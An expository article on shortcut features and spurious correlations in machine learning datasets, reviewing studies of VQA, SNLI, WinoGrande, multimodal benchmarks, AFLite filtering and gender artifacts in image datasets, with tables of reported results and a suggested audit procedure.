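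Balancing the questions could not have removed the rule that predicts "tennis" when the question asks about a sport and the image contains a racket. If the original example asked "What sport is this?" about a tennis match, a worker had to find a photo of another sport, which would rarely contain a racket. The new photo makes "tennis" a less common answer to the question, but it doesn't change how often "tennis" is right when the image contains a racket. To balance the combination, the dataset would need many more sport questions about images that contain a racket but show another sport.

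It is debatable whether the dataset should have these combinations. A racket in the image is good evidence of tennis, and using it requires both the question and the image, as the task intends. The rule becomes a shortcut when a model applies it without considering what the question asks about. Dancette and colleagues point out that their rules ignore word order and the positions of objects.

To test how well such rules predict answers, they combined 115,718 of them into a classifier. Every rule that matches an example votes, weighted by its accuracy in training. They then divided the validation set into examples that at least one matching rule gets right and counterexamples, which every matching rule gets wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent. UpDown and VilBERT are neural networks that receive the question and the objects detected in the image.

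| Model | All examples | At least one rule right | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 42.3 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Question only | 44.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 |
| UpDown | 63.5 | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| VilBERT | 67.8 | 80.5 | 39.2 |

On the original VQA, the rules scored 44.7% and the question-only model 49.2%. The question-only model lost about five points on the balanced version, while the rules lost less than two and a half. We would expect this if balancing the questions weakened clues in the questions more than clues that combine them with the images, although the two versions also differ in size.

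The drop on the counterexamples is harder to interpret. Most yes/no questions are in the easier group, while the counterexamples include many "what", "where" and "why" questions with more possible answers. Even a model that used no shortcuts would probably do worse on them. Some counterexamples also come from recognition errors, such as a scooter labelled as a skateboard, although the results were similar with object labels made by people.

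Individual rules provide more direct evidence. One rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 validation examples and is wrong for seven of them. UpDown and VilBERT answered "surfing" for all 55, so they made the same seven mistakes. The question-only model did so for 24% of them. However, Dancette and colleagues chose the rules that best matched the models' answers, so this example does not show how often models follow such rules.

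They also applied seven methods for reducing bias to UpDown. Six of these had raised its score by 4 to 19 points on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset that penalises guessing from the type of question. On the counterexamples, the seven methods changed its score by between −1.7 and +0.5 points.

### Matching words in two sentences

In text, a feature combination can depend on how words in different sentences correspond. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) searched for such patterns with a grammar, which describes a sentence as a tree of phrases. For SNLI, the grammar builds the premise and hypothesis from a single tree and matches each word in one sentence with a word in the other or with nothing. If the premise is "A man is walking" and the hypothesis is "A woman is walking", it can match "man" with "woman".

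They fitted the grammar to about 65,000 sentence pairs without using the labels. They then ranked the parts of the trees by mutual information, which measures how much a part's presence or absence reveals about the label. The sample had the same number of examples for each label, but they did not balance individual words.

Many of the strongest patterns for contradiction replace a word with its opposite or with an alternative. To see what the matching adds, Friedman and colleagues compared each pattern with two simpler versions. One requires only that each word appears somewhere in its sentence, and the other requires only that the hypothesis contains its word. For each group of similar words, the table gives the share of examples that have the label shown in brackets, calculated from Friedman and colleagues' counts. A balanced share would be 33%.

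| Pattern | Hypothesis word alone | Both words present | Words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different subject, such as man/woman (contradiction) | 36% | 66% | 91% |
| Different verb, such as standing/sitting (contradiction) | 46% | 84% | 93% |
| Different adjective, such as black/white (contradiction) | 46% | 59% | 77% |
| Same verb, such as walking/walking (entailment) | 39% | 51% | 68% |

The first row comes closest to the theoretical case, in which individual features are balanced but their combination predicts the label. As a group, the hypothesis words are nearly balanced. The premise words should be nearly balanced too, because SNLI workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption. But when the grammar matches the two words, 91% of the examples are contradictions. The 36% is an average, so individual words such as "cat" may be more skewed.

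The grammar was less useful for QQP, the duplicate-question task, where balanced data would have 50% duplicates. When the second question contains one of a group of common question words, such as "how", 51% of the pairs are duplicates. The share rises to 60% when the first question also contains a corresponding word, but requiring the two words to match adds almost nothing.

Some patterns in SNLI partly reflect the task itself. If "man" in one sentence and "woman" in the other refer to the same person, the sentences contradict each other. But a photo can show both a man and a woman, in which case both sentences may be true. A model uses the pattern as a shortcut when it predicts contradiction without checking whether the two words refer to the same person.

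BERT, fine-tuned on these data, was right for 97% of the validation examples that followed the subject pattern and 62% of those that broke it. For the verb pattern, the figures were 99% and 56%. RoBERTa showed smaller gaps. The validation set contained few exceptions (even the training set had only 50 for the verb pattern), and some may have been difficult for other reasons.

Friedman and colleagues therefore also edited examples to break the patterns. In one, the premise describes two black dogs on a beach, and they changed the hypothesis to "The dogs are playing with a white ball." The colours describe different things, so the correct label is neutral. They made one or more such edits to each of 281 examples that BERT had originally classified correctly. For 71% of these examples, at least one edit led BERT to predict contradiction. BERT had apparently learned to treat opposite adjectives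 as a sign of contradiction regardless of which nouns they described.

A training method that gives more weight to examples that break known patterns reduced this error rate only from 71% to 69%. For edits that added an adjective such as "sad" to a hypothesis, it reduced the error rate from 46% to 29%. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few exceptions to the pattern of opposites. This shortage would also limit attempts to balance the pattern by removing examples.

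Their search also found predictive phrases within a single text. IMDb film reviews containing ratings such as "10/10" were positive 99% of the time, and those containing ratings such as "3/10" were negative 97% of the time. The number 10 occurs in both, so it is far less informative without the number before it. A rating is the reviewer's verdict, but a model that relies on it can ignore the rest of the review.

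### What partial-input tests miss

Tests with partial-input models can reveal a clue in one part of the input, but not one that requires both parts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI. The table shows which label each combination of code words stands for.

| | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
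|---|---|---|---|
| Premise code A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise code C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise code E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears once with each label, so neither code predicts the label by itself, but the two together determine it. On a dataset of only these nine combinations, a hypothesis-only or premise-only model would do no better than chance, while a model that sees both codes could reach 100% accuracy without understanding a sentence. This is a three-label version of the four phrases with "very", "not", "good" and "bad", except that the codes have no meaning and are clearly a shortcut.

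Feng and colleagues looked for joint clues in the real SNLI, without balancing its words, by training a BERT classifier on the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun raised accuracy from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for a model that received both full sentences. They describe this as solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which matches the net gain of 4.5 points divided by that model's error rate of 29.9%.

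In one test example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". A model given only the hypothesis answered entailment, but a model also given that noun correctly answered contradiction. The training examples closest to this one in the second model's internal representations included captions about children smiling at a camera. The model had probably learned that someone near a camera is unlikely to be crying, which is a plausible guess but not an inference from the premise.

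Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to artifacts because a single noun seems useless to a person. This is convincing for "camera", but less so for all 4.5 points. In another of their examples, the last noun is "train", the premise mentions a toy train, and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys. The noun is therefore related to why the answer is entailment.

Using partial-input models to build a dataset does not solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose builders selected wrong answers that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers misclassified as correct. BERT, a stronger model that received the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

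*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that high scores on partial-input tests show that a clue exists, but not that a model with the full input uses it. The paper tests models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a clue in the record of the agent's work but leaves the error in place, so a change in the model's answer must come from the clue.

### Recent searches in text and preference data

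*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) also uses edits, but a language model first proposes the patterns to test. The model receives unlabelled examples and writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, so the patterns can cover both sentences of a pair, as well as properties such as length. A pattern passes the first stage if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

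They applied the method to a sample of MultiNLI with equally frequent labels but no balancing of words. One pattern they found matches examples whose premise contains "always" or "every" and whose hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Its odds ratio for contradiction is 10.01, so the odds of that label are about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. For "never" alone, the ratio is 2.86. If about a third of the other examples are contradictions, then so are roughly 83% of the examples with the pattern and 59% of those with "never".

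The second stage tests whether a trained classifier relies on the pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and another language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier then assigns a lower probability to the associated label, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it used the pattern. By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns they selected and RoBERTa used six, but neither used the combination of "always" and "never".

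So a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on those words. The combination also usually expresses a real contradiction, and a model that detects the contradiction from meaning should give the same answer after a rewrite that preserves it.

The results for film reviews raise the same issue. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns made of sentiment words, and BERT relied on none of them. They explain that the task measures such words. But an edit that keeps a review positive may replace "wonderful" with another positive word, so the test can show that a classifier doesn't depend on one expression, but not that it ignores sentiment words altogether.

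They also searched RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score the responses of other language models. Each example in their analysis has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the preference label every time. In another part, most of the strongest clues came from the length and formatting of the rejected responses. In the Precise_IF part, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

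Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model used these patterns, so their results describe only the data. Length and formatting are single features, so these patterns show that the benchmark is unbalanced, not that a combination of features still predicts labels after balancing. The search found no pattern in Precise_IF, but one may still exist, because the search covers only patterns that the language model can propose and write as code.

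### Where newer multimodal benchmarks stand

Many newer benchmarks that combine images and text still fail simpler tests. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan et al., 2025) examined 23 image-and-text benchmarks by replacing either the image or the question with one from another example and taking the majority vote of three models. Only four, MME, POPE, COCO and V*, depended mainly on the image and question together.

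POPE and MME ask questions with opposite answers about the same images, so models can't infer the answer from the image alone. Most other benchmarks had clues to the answer in either the image or the question. With the correct question and a random image, the models scored 35 points above chance on AI2D, a test about diagrams. With the correct image and a random question, they scored 41 points above chance on MMBench.

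The MMBench result may itself involve a combination of features. Madaan and colleagues describe models that ignore the question and choose the answer option that best fits the image, which requires combining the image with the options. Newer models still have this weakness. Two Qwen models from 2025 scored about ten points higher on MMBench than a model from 2024, but their scores without the correct question also rose considerably.

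The four benchmarks that passed could still contain joint shortcuts. The rule about rackets and sport needs the right image and the right question, just as real understanding does, so swapping in either one from another example can't distinguish the two. Overall scores can also hide simpler clues. With a random image, the models did little better than chance on COCO overall, but much better on questions about the relative location of objects.

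Some benchmark builders now report that classifiers given only one part of the input perform near chance. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) presents VAD-R, a test of whether models recognise questions that cannot be answered from an image. On its 300-question test set, simple classifiers trained to detect the unanswerable questions reached 48.2% accuracy from the question alone and 47.6% from the image alone. In two parts of an older benchmark, MM-UPD, the question text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly or almost perfectly. VAD-R is a clear improvement, but Feng and colleagues' code words would also pass these single-input checks.

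A benchmark can also balance a relation between two inputs. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) does this for models that receive images and sound by taking two examples with different answers and making all four combinations of their images and audio. The next table shows the labels for a question about the audio.

| | Audio from example 1 | Audio from example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image from example 1 | Answer 1 (matched) | Answer 2 (mismatched) |
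| Image from example 2 | Answer 1 (mismatched) | Answer 2 (matched) |

Each image occurs once with each answer, and so does each kind of pair, matched or mismatched. Neither the image nor whether the pair matches predicts the answer on its own, but together they determine it. With the first image, for example, a match means answer 1 and a mismatch means answer 2. A model that uses this combination still has to do the task, because it needs the audio to tell whether the pair matches.

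The method works because the question concerns only one of the two inputs. If a question requires both the image and the audio, a mismatched pair has no known answer, so *Seeing What Should Be Heard* keeps only the two original examples. This makes the relation between image and audio hardest to balance for questions whose answers depend on it.

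## What pretrained models still find in balanced data

Once someone writes down a rule about rackets or matching words, a dataset builder can count how often it holds. But a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general collection of text or images, also uses features that nobody has listed. It turns each input into a long list of numbers called an embedding, from which a classifier can predict the label. These numbers have no names, and they differ from one model to the next.

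Embeddings also let a model learn a pattern from few examples. A word-counting classifier must learn "loved", "enjoyed" and "adored" separately. A pretrained model gives these words similar embeddings, so examples with any of them support the same rule, even if each word is too rare to test or balance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. RoBERTa scored 72.0% with all 550,000 training examples and 70.4% with a random sixth of them.

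### Balanced words, separable embeddings

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) found this problem in *WinoGrande*, a dataset whose design already balances most words. It is a large successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote WinoGrande's problems in pairs like this, called twins. In a complete pair, every word that the twins share occurs once with each answer, so only the changed word can predict the answer by itself.

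Sakaguchi and colleagues computed RoBERTa embeddings for the problems and compared those whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second. The two groups were far apart along the direction in which the embeddings varied most, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.53 (identical distributions have a divergence of 0). Removing problems at random reduced the divergence to 2.51, and keeping only the twins whose words were least informative about the answer reduced it only slightly more, to 2.42.

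One pattern behind the separation was a match in sentiment between words in the sentence. In one problem, a monkey loves to play with some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Them" refers to the balls, so the positive word "exciting" describes the thing he loves. The twin replaces "exciting" with "dull", which makes "them" refer to the blocks he ignores. No single word predicts the answer, but a model can get both twins right by matching words of the same sentiment.

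Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a bias in the dataset, although a person might well reason the same way about the monkey. The separation may also partly reflect RoBERTa's ability to solve the problems. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 of them before computing the embeddings, so each embedding probably contains the model's best guess at the answer, however the model arrived at it.

### How AFLite works

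To remove such patterns without having to name them, Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". On WinoGrande it worked as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 problems, using another 1,000 to check its progress. Discard these 6,000 problems.
2. Compute and store an embedding for each of the remaining problems.
3. Draw 10,000 problems at random and train a linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings. Record its predictions for all the other problems.
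4. Repeat step 3 until there are 64 classifiers, each with its own random training set.
5. Score each problem by the share of its recorded predictions that are correct.
6. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, leaving any that score below 0.75.
7. Go back to step 3 with the problems that are left. Stop when fewer than 500 qualify for removal or fewer than 10,000 remain.

At the start, a typical problem is outside the training set for about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 45 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, it scores 0.90 and AFLite is likely to remove it. If 30 do, it scores 0.60 and stays. The filter kept 12,282 problems, and the divergence between the two groups of embeddings fell to 0.12. That drop is weak evidence about other models, because AFLite used the same embeddings to choose which problems to remove.

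Le Bras and colleagues describe the aim mathematically. Let S be the set of examples that the filter keeps, and let s(i) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random part of S without example i predicts i's label correctly. The average

R = (1/|S|) Σ s(i)

is the accuracy that such classifiers can expect on new examples from the same set. Ideally, a builder would choose the subset of a given minimum size with the lowest R. There are far too many subsets to try, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples in batches and recalculates the scores each time.

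When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples. The full procedure, which includes the recalculation, left the same number of examples, but RoBERTa scored 62.6% on them.

They also tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The points lay in concentric circles, and the task was to tell which circle a point belonged to. A linear classifier can't do this from the positions alone, but they gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the answer, which a linear classifier could use. AFLite removed many of these points, and the filtered data were again hard for a linear classifier but solvable for a nonlinear one.

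AFLite can separate the shortcut from the task here because only the shortcut is linear. A good pretrained model may make the task linear too, by producing embeddings from which a simple classifier can predict the correct answer. In that case, AFLite removes examples that the model solves by doing the task as well as those it solves by a shortcut.

### Why a stronger model finds what the filter missed

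R depends on the embeddings and the type of classifier, so a low R for one model does not guarantee a low R for a model with other features. Fine-tuning also changes a model's embeddings, so even the filtering model can develop features that the filter did not cover. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three models of increasing strength: ESIM, an older network that starts from fixed word vectors, and the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

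| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo embeddings | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

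RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the data filtered with ESIM and 62.6% on the data filtered with RoBERTa itself. The weaker filter therefore left many examples that were easy for RoBERTa. Stronger filters also removed more data, but the smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% on unfiltered SNLI when trained on 92,000 random examples.

Some of the examples that ESIM's filter left may be easy for RoBERTa because it is better at inference. The hypothesis-only rows give a cleaner comparison because inference is impossible without the premise. RoBERTa's hypothesis-only score falls from 53.6% to 48.5% when RoBERTa replaces ESIM as the filter, so ESIM's filter had left some clues in the hypotheses. BERT's score is lowest after filtering with BERT, which suggests that a filter is best at removing the clues its own model uses.

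Even after the strongest filter, a model that doesn't see the premise scores about 48%. If the three labels are still equally frequent, guessing would score about 33%, so the residual signal (the accuracy above chance that a shortcut still reaches) would be about 15 points.

People also did worse on the filtered data, by about ten points with the strongest filter. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may have removed some examples that were simply easy. The remaining examples probably also include more with disputed labels. The same causes must account for part of the drop in the models' scores.

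### The cycle of datasets and models

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe these developments as an arms race. Builders filter a dataset until current models do badly on it, larger models then solve it within a year or two, and builders filter the next dataset more aggressively. They give these scores, which are now history:

| Dataset | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Choose the most plausible continuation | 59% | 86% |
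| HellaSWAG | The same, with harder wrong answers | 47% | 93% |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things the text refers to | 79% | 90% |

Schwartz and Stanovsky report similar rises on three other datasets, including a rise from 47% to 94% on ReCoRD, a test of reading comprehension. The later scores date from 2018 to 2021. They say that models often outperformed humans, but the 90% score on WinoGrande was below the 94% that Sakaguchi and colleagues measured for people.

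Schwartz and Stanovsky see the rising scores as evidence that larger models exploit subtler correlations. But scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task. To choose between the two explanations, we need to know how the models got their answers.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this on WinoGrande with a RoBERTa model that had been among the best when the dataset appeared. They took the 568 development problems that still had a twin and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both twins right. Accuracy fell from 71.5% on single problems to 58.5% on pairs. Some drop was inevitable, since random guessing gets 50% of single problems right but only 25% of pairs.

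The two figures imply that RoBERTa got both twins right in 166 of the 284 pairs, one right in 74 and neither right in 44. Twins have opposite answers, so in the 74 pairs where the model got exactly one right, it gave the same answer to both despite the changed word. In the other 210 pairs it changed its answer, and it got both twins right in 79% of them. A shortcut that ignores the changed word therefore can't explain most of this score. Matching positive with positive could still contribute, because it uses the changed word. Elazar and colleagues note that their scoring does not penalise a shortcut that solves both twins.

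They also removed both candidates from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", in which no one could tell what "it" refers to. RoBERTa got 53.1% of single problems and 31.1% of pairs right, where guessing would get about 50% and 25%. With 568 problems, the 95% margin of error is about four points for single problems and five and a half for pairs. The first score is therefore compatible with guessing, but the second is slightly above that range, so the fragments may contain a weak signal.

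The original Winograd Schema Challenge did worse on this test, although experts wrote it. With the candidates removed, RoBERTa got 60.7% of single problems and 40.4% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues think AFLite may be why WinoGrande contains fewer artifacts. Another possible reason for the gap is that RoBERTa's pretraining data included some of the older problems, which were on the web. RoBERTa solved the trophy and suitcase pair without the words "trophy" and "suitcase", and Elazar and colleagues found signs that it had memorised that example. Balancing a dataset cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining.

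Elazar and colleagues also tested pretrained models without training them on WinoGrande. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer, hid the changed word, and had the model choose between, for example, "large" and "small". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, solved 58.7% of single problems but only 20.8% of pairs. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models perform at random and that most of the progress came from training on WinoGrande.

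"Random" is too strong a word for this result. If both figures cover the same pairs, ALBERT chose the same word for both twins in about 76% of them, which always makes exactly one answer right. It got both right in about 21% and both wrong in only about 3%, so when it chose different words for the twins, it was usually correct. The pair score is low mainly because ALBERT usually chose the same word regardless of what the sentence described.

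So the rise in WinoGrande scores is weak evidence for Schwartz and Stanovsky's explanation. The clues outside the candidates were too weak to account for much of RoBERTa's score, and Elazar and colleagues did not test the model that later reached 90%. The hypothesis-only results on filtered SNLI are better evidence that shortcuts survive, because they directly measure the signal that remains after filtering.

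### Measuring the residual signal

Partial-input tests also work for questions and answers. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on QNLI's answer sentences without the questions. It scored 63.9% on the original dataset and 59.4% after AFLite. If the two labels are equally frequent, guessing would score 50%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. (Their table swaps the names of QNLI and MultiNLI, but their text identifies the results correctly.)

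Brown and colleagues update the method by training a language model on the test set's own questions and options, without the images or video. They divide the test set into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. They then compare the result with the same model's score before this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability, in per cent, that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

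| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding. Qwen2-7B learned VSI-Bench's patterns from only about 4,000 questions. The benchmark's builders generated most of these questions from templates, so the same kinds of question and answer recur many times.

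The comparison with MMStar shows why the training step is useful. MMStar's builders had removed questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so a test of what models can already answer without the image would have shown little difference between the two. After training, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

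The gain on CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs and between ways of dividing the questions. On MMMU, the model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points even though the probability of the correct option fell slightly. To check whether the model was learning about particular rooms, Brown and colleagues repeated the VSI-Bench test with all questions about the same scene in the same part of the data. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, but the score of a simpler classifier that used hand-written features fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

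Removing the most predictable questions reduced the spurious signal but did not eliminate it. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. Fine-tuning a video model on separate questions from the same templates raised its score without the video by 18.8 points on the original benchmark and by 11.7 points on the filtered one.

### An audit step by step

A dataset builder can combine these methods into one procedure:

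1. Withhold a part of the input that the task requires, such as the premise, the image or the question.
2. Set the chance level. For multiple-choice questions, this is the average of 1 divided by the number of options, which is 41.8% for CV-Bench. If some labels or option positions are more common, use the score from always choosing the most common one.
3. Score a pretrained model on the remaining input before any training on the dataset.
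4. Divide the examples into five parts, keeping related ones together, such as twins, questions about one scene or texts by one writer.
5. Train the model on four parts and test it on the fifth. Repeat until every example has a prediction.
6. Calculate the accuracy p̂ and its 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of examples.
7. Repeat the training with other random divisions and a stronger model.

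Step 4 is especially important for balanced data because separating twins can push a classifier's accuracy below chance even when the data contain a real clue, as with the four phrases about "good" and "bad".

With 1,000 two-option questions and an accuracy of 54%, the interval runs from 50.9% to 57.1%, which just excludes chance. Measuring accuracy to within two points takes about 2,400 questions. The formula is valid only if the examples are independent. If many of them share a scene or a writer, the builder should instead resample whole groups many times and see how much the accuracy varies.

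| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance, and higher than before training | The remaining input contains patterns that help to predict the label | Whether models with the full input use those patterns |
| Above chance, but no higher than before training | The model already knew some of the answers | Whether it used general knowledge or had seen the test |
| Interval includes chance | This model found no signal clearly larger than chance variation | Whether a stronger model or more data would reveal one |
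| Below chance | The division has probably separated related examples | Whether a signal exists, until a new division keeps them together |

MMMU comes close to the second case, since GPT-4o did well without the image but training added little. None of these results rules out a joint shortcut, which a model can use only when it has both parts of the input.

The audit has to withhold something the task needs, because a classifier that scores well on the full input may just be able to do the task. AFLite's scores therefore can't identify shortcuts on their own. Even with partial input, some correct answers come from sensible guesses about the world, so a builder still has to read the questions that the model gets right.

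### Gender in balanced images

Images contain many unlabelled features, so balancing the labelled ones may leave a large signal in the rest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied this with gender in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained them to name the objects in photographs from COCO and the activities in photographs from imSitu. The networks did not have to predict gender. They labelled each photograph as man or woman using annotations and captions.

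Wang and colleagues balanced the data by removing photographs until each object or activity occurred about equally often with men and women. They then trained classifiers, which they call attackers, to guess gender. One attacker used the list of correct objects or activities, and another used the outputs of the network trained to recognize them. Because a list with mistakes reveals less about gender, they also tested an attacker on the correct list with enough random errors added to match the network's accuracy. They define bias amplification as the difference between the attackers' accuracy on the network's outputs and on the list with errors. All the attackers were trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so chance was 50%.

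| Data | Gender guessed from correct labels | From labels with random errors | From the network's outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels revealed little about gender, but the network's outputs still revealed a good deal, and the amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose men and women cook equally often in the training photographs, and children often appear in cooking scenes. The network may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the network will then predict cooking more often for women.

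Their claim that models amplify bias as much with balancing as without it concerns the difference between the two attackers, not the total amount of information about gender, which fell by about seven points on COCO. The comparison also favours finding amplification, because the attacker using the network's outputs received a graded score for every object, while the one using the labels received only yes or no. Graded scores can carry more information even when the network makes no systematic mistakes. Neither point changes the main result that the outputs still revealed gender after balancing, especially on imSitu.

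In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) looked for the features responsible by training classifiers to predict the gender label from altered COCO photographs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random photograph labelled female than to a random one labelled male. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

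| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full photograph | 93.4% |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object were present | 75.4% |
| The photograph with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| A list covering only 10 randomly chosen kinds of object | 58.0% |
| Only the rectangle's size and position | 58.0% |
| Only the photograph's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Many features of an image correlate with its gender label. Skateboards and ties were among the objects most associated with men, and handbags and hair dryers among those most associated with women. People labelled female also took up more of the picture on average, 18% compared with 13% for people labelled male. Meister and colleagues think average colour helps predict the label because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups of people with lighter skin.

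The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has its own gender biases. With a network pretrained on photographs without people, the AUC with the person covered was 68.6%, almost as high as with the ImageNet network. The classifiers also did better than chance on photographs from another dataset, OpenImages, so the clues are not specific to COCO.

About 69% of the people in these COCO photographs were labelled male. Meister and colleagues repeated the covering experiments with equal numbers of men and women and reported similar results. This made the two groups equal in size but did not balance each object between them, which Wang and colleagues' procedure does. The results from Meister and colleagues therefore show how many features a dataset builder would have to balance, not how much signal would remain after balancing them all.

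Many of those features are also part of what the networks have to recognise. Wang and colleagues trained a network to cover the parts of a photograph that reveal gender while leaving the objects recognisable. Meister and colleagues later applied the same method to COCO and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background, not on the person.

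## Which correlations should be removed

A network that names the objects in photographs has to recognise ties and handbags, which are also clues to gender. Removing every such clue from a dataset would therefore remove part of the task. Somebody has to decide which correlations are unwanted, and researchers disagree about how to decide.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable affects the other, for example because a third variable affects both. Few papers on machine learning use this definition. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) sorts 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Some papers give more than one reason.

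| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

These reasons often coincide. One of Bell and Wang's examples is a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to use a metal marker that technicians place next to the patient. The marker has nothing to do with pneumonia, a doctor would ignore it, and because its position differs between hospitals, a model that relies on it could misdiagnose patients at a new hospital.

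In other cases the reasons conflict. Tidal range and night brightness are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to help with prediction.

### Removing every single-word correlation

Gardner and colleagues want no single word to carry information about the label, because context can reverse what any word implies. "Amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but negation or sarcasm can turn it into criticism, as a competent speaker of English knows. In their view, a model that relies on the word alone has learned how often people use "amazing" as praise, not how words combine to produce meaning.

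Such a model will also do worse where people write differently. Suppose 5% of the reviews containing "amazing" are negative on one website and 30% are negative on another. The rule "*amazing* means positive" is right 95% of the time on the first site and 70% on the second, although the word means the same thing on both.

Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, but call it a "red herring" for anyone who wants to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their case is therefore strongest for test sets meant to measure understanding.

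Even there, it doesn't follow that half of the reviews with "amazing" should be negative, because context can reverse a word's meaning without doing so half the time. A test set in which 20% of these reviews are negative can also expose a model that relies on the word, if the test set's builder reports accuracy on the negative ones separately. The advantage of exact balance is that relying on the word lowers the overall score, so nobody has to know in advance which words to check.

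Eisenstein objects that the standard treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "The pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentiment the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

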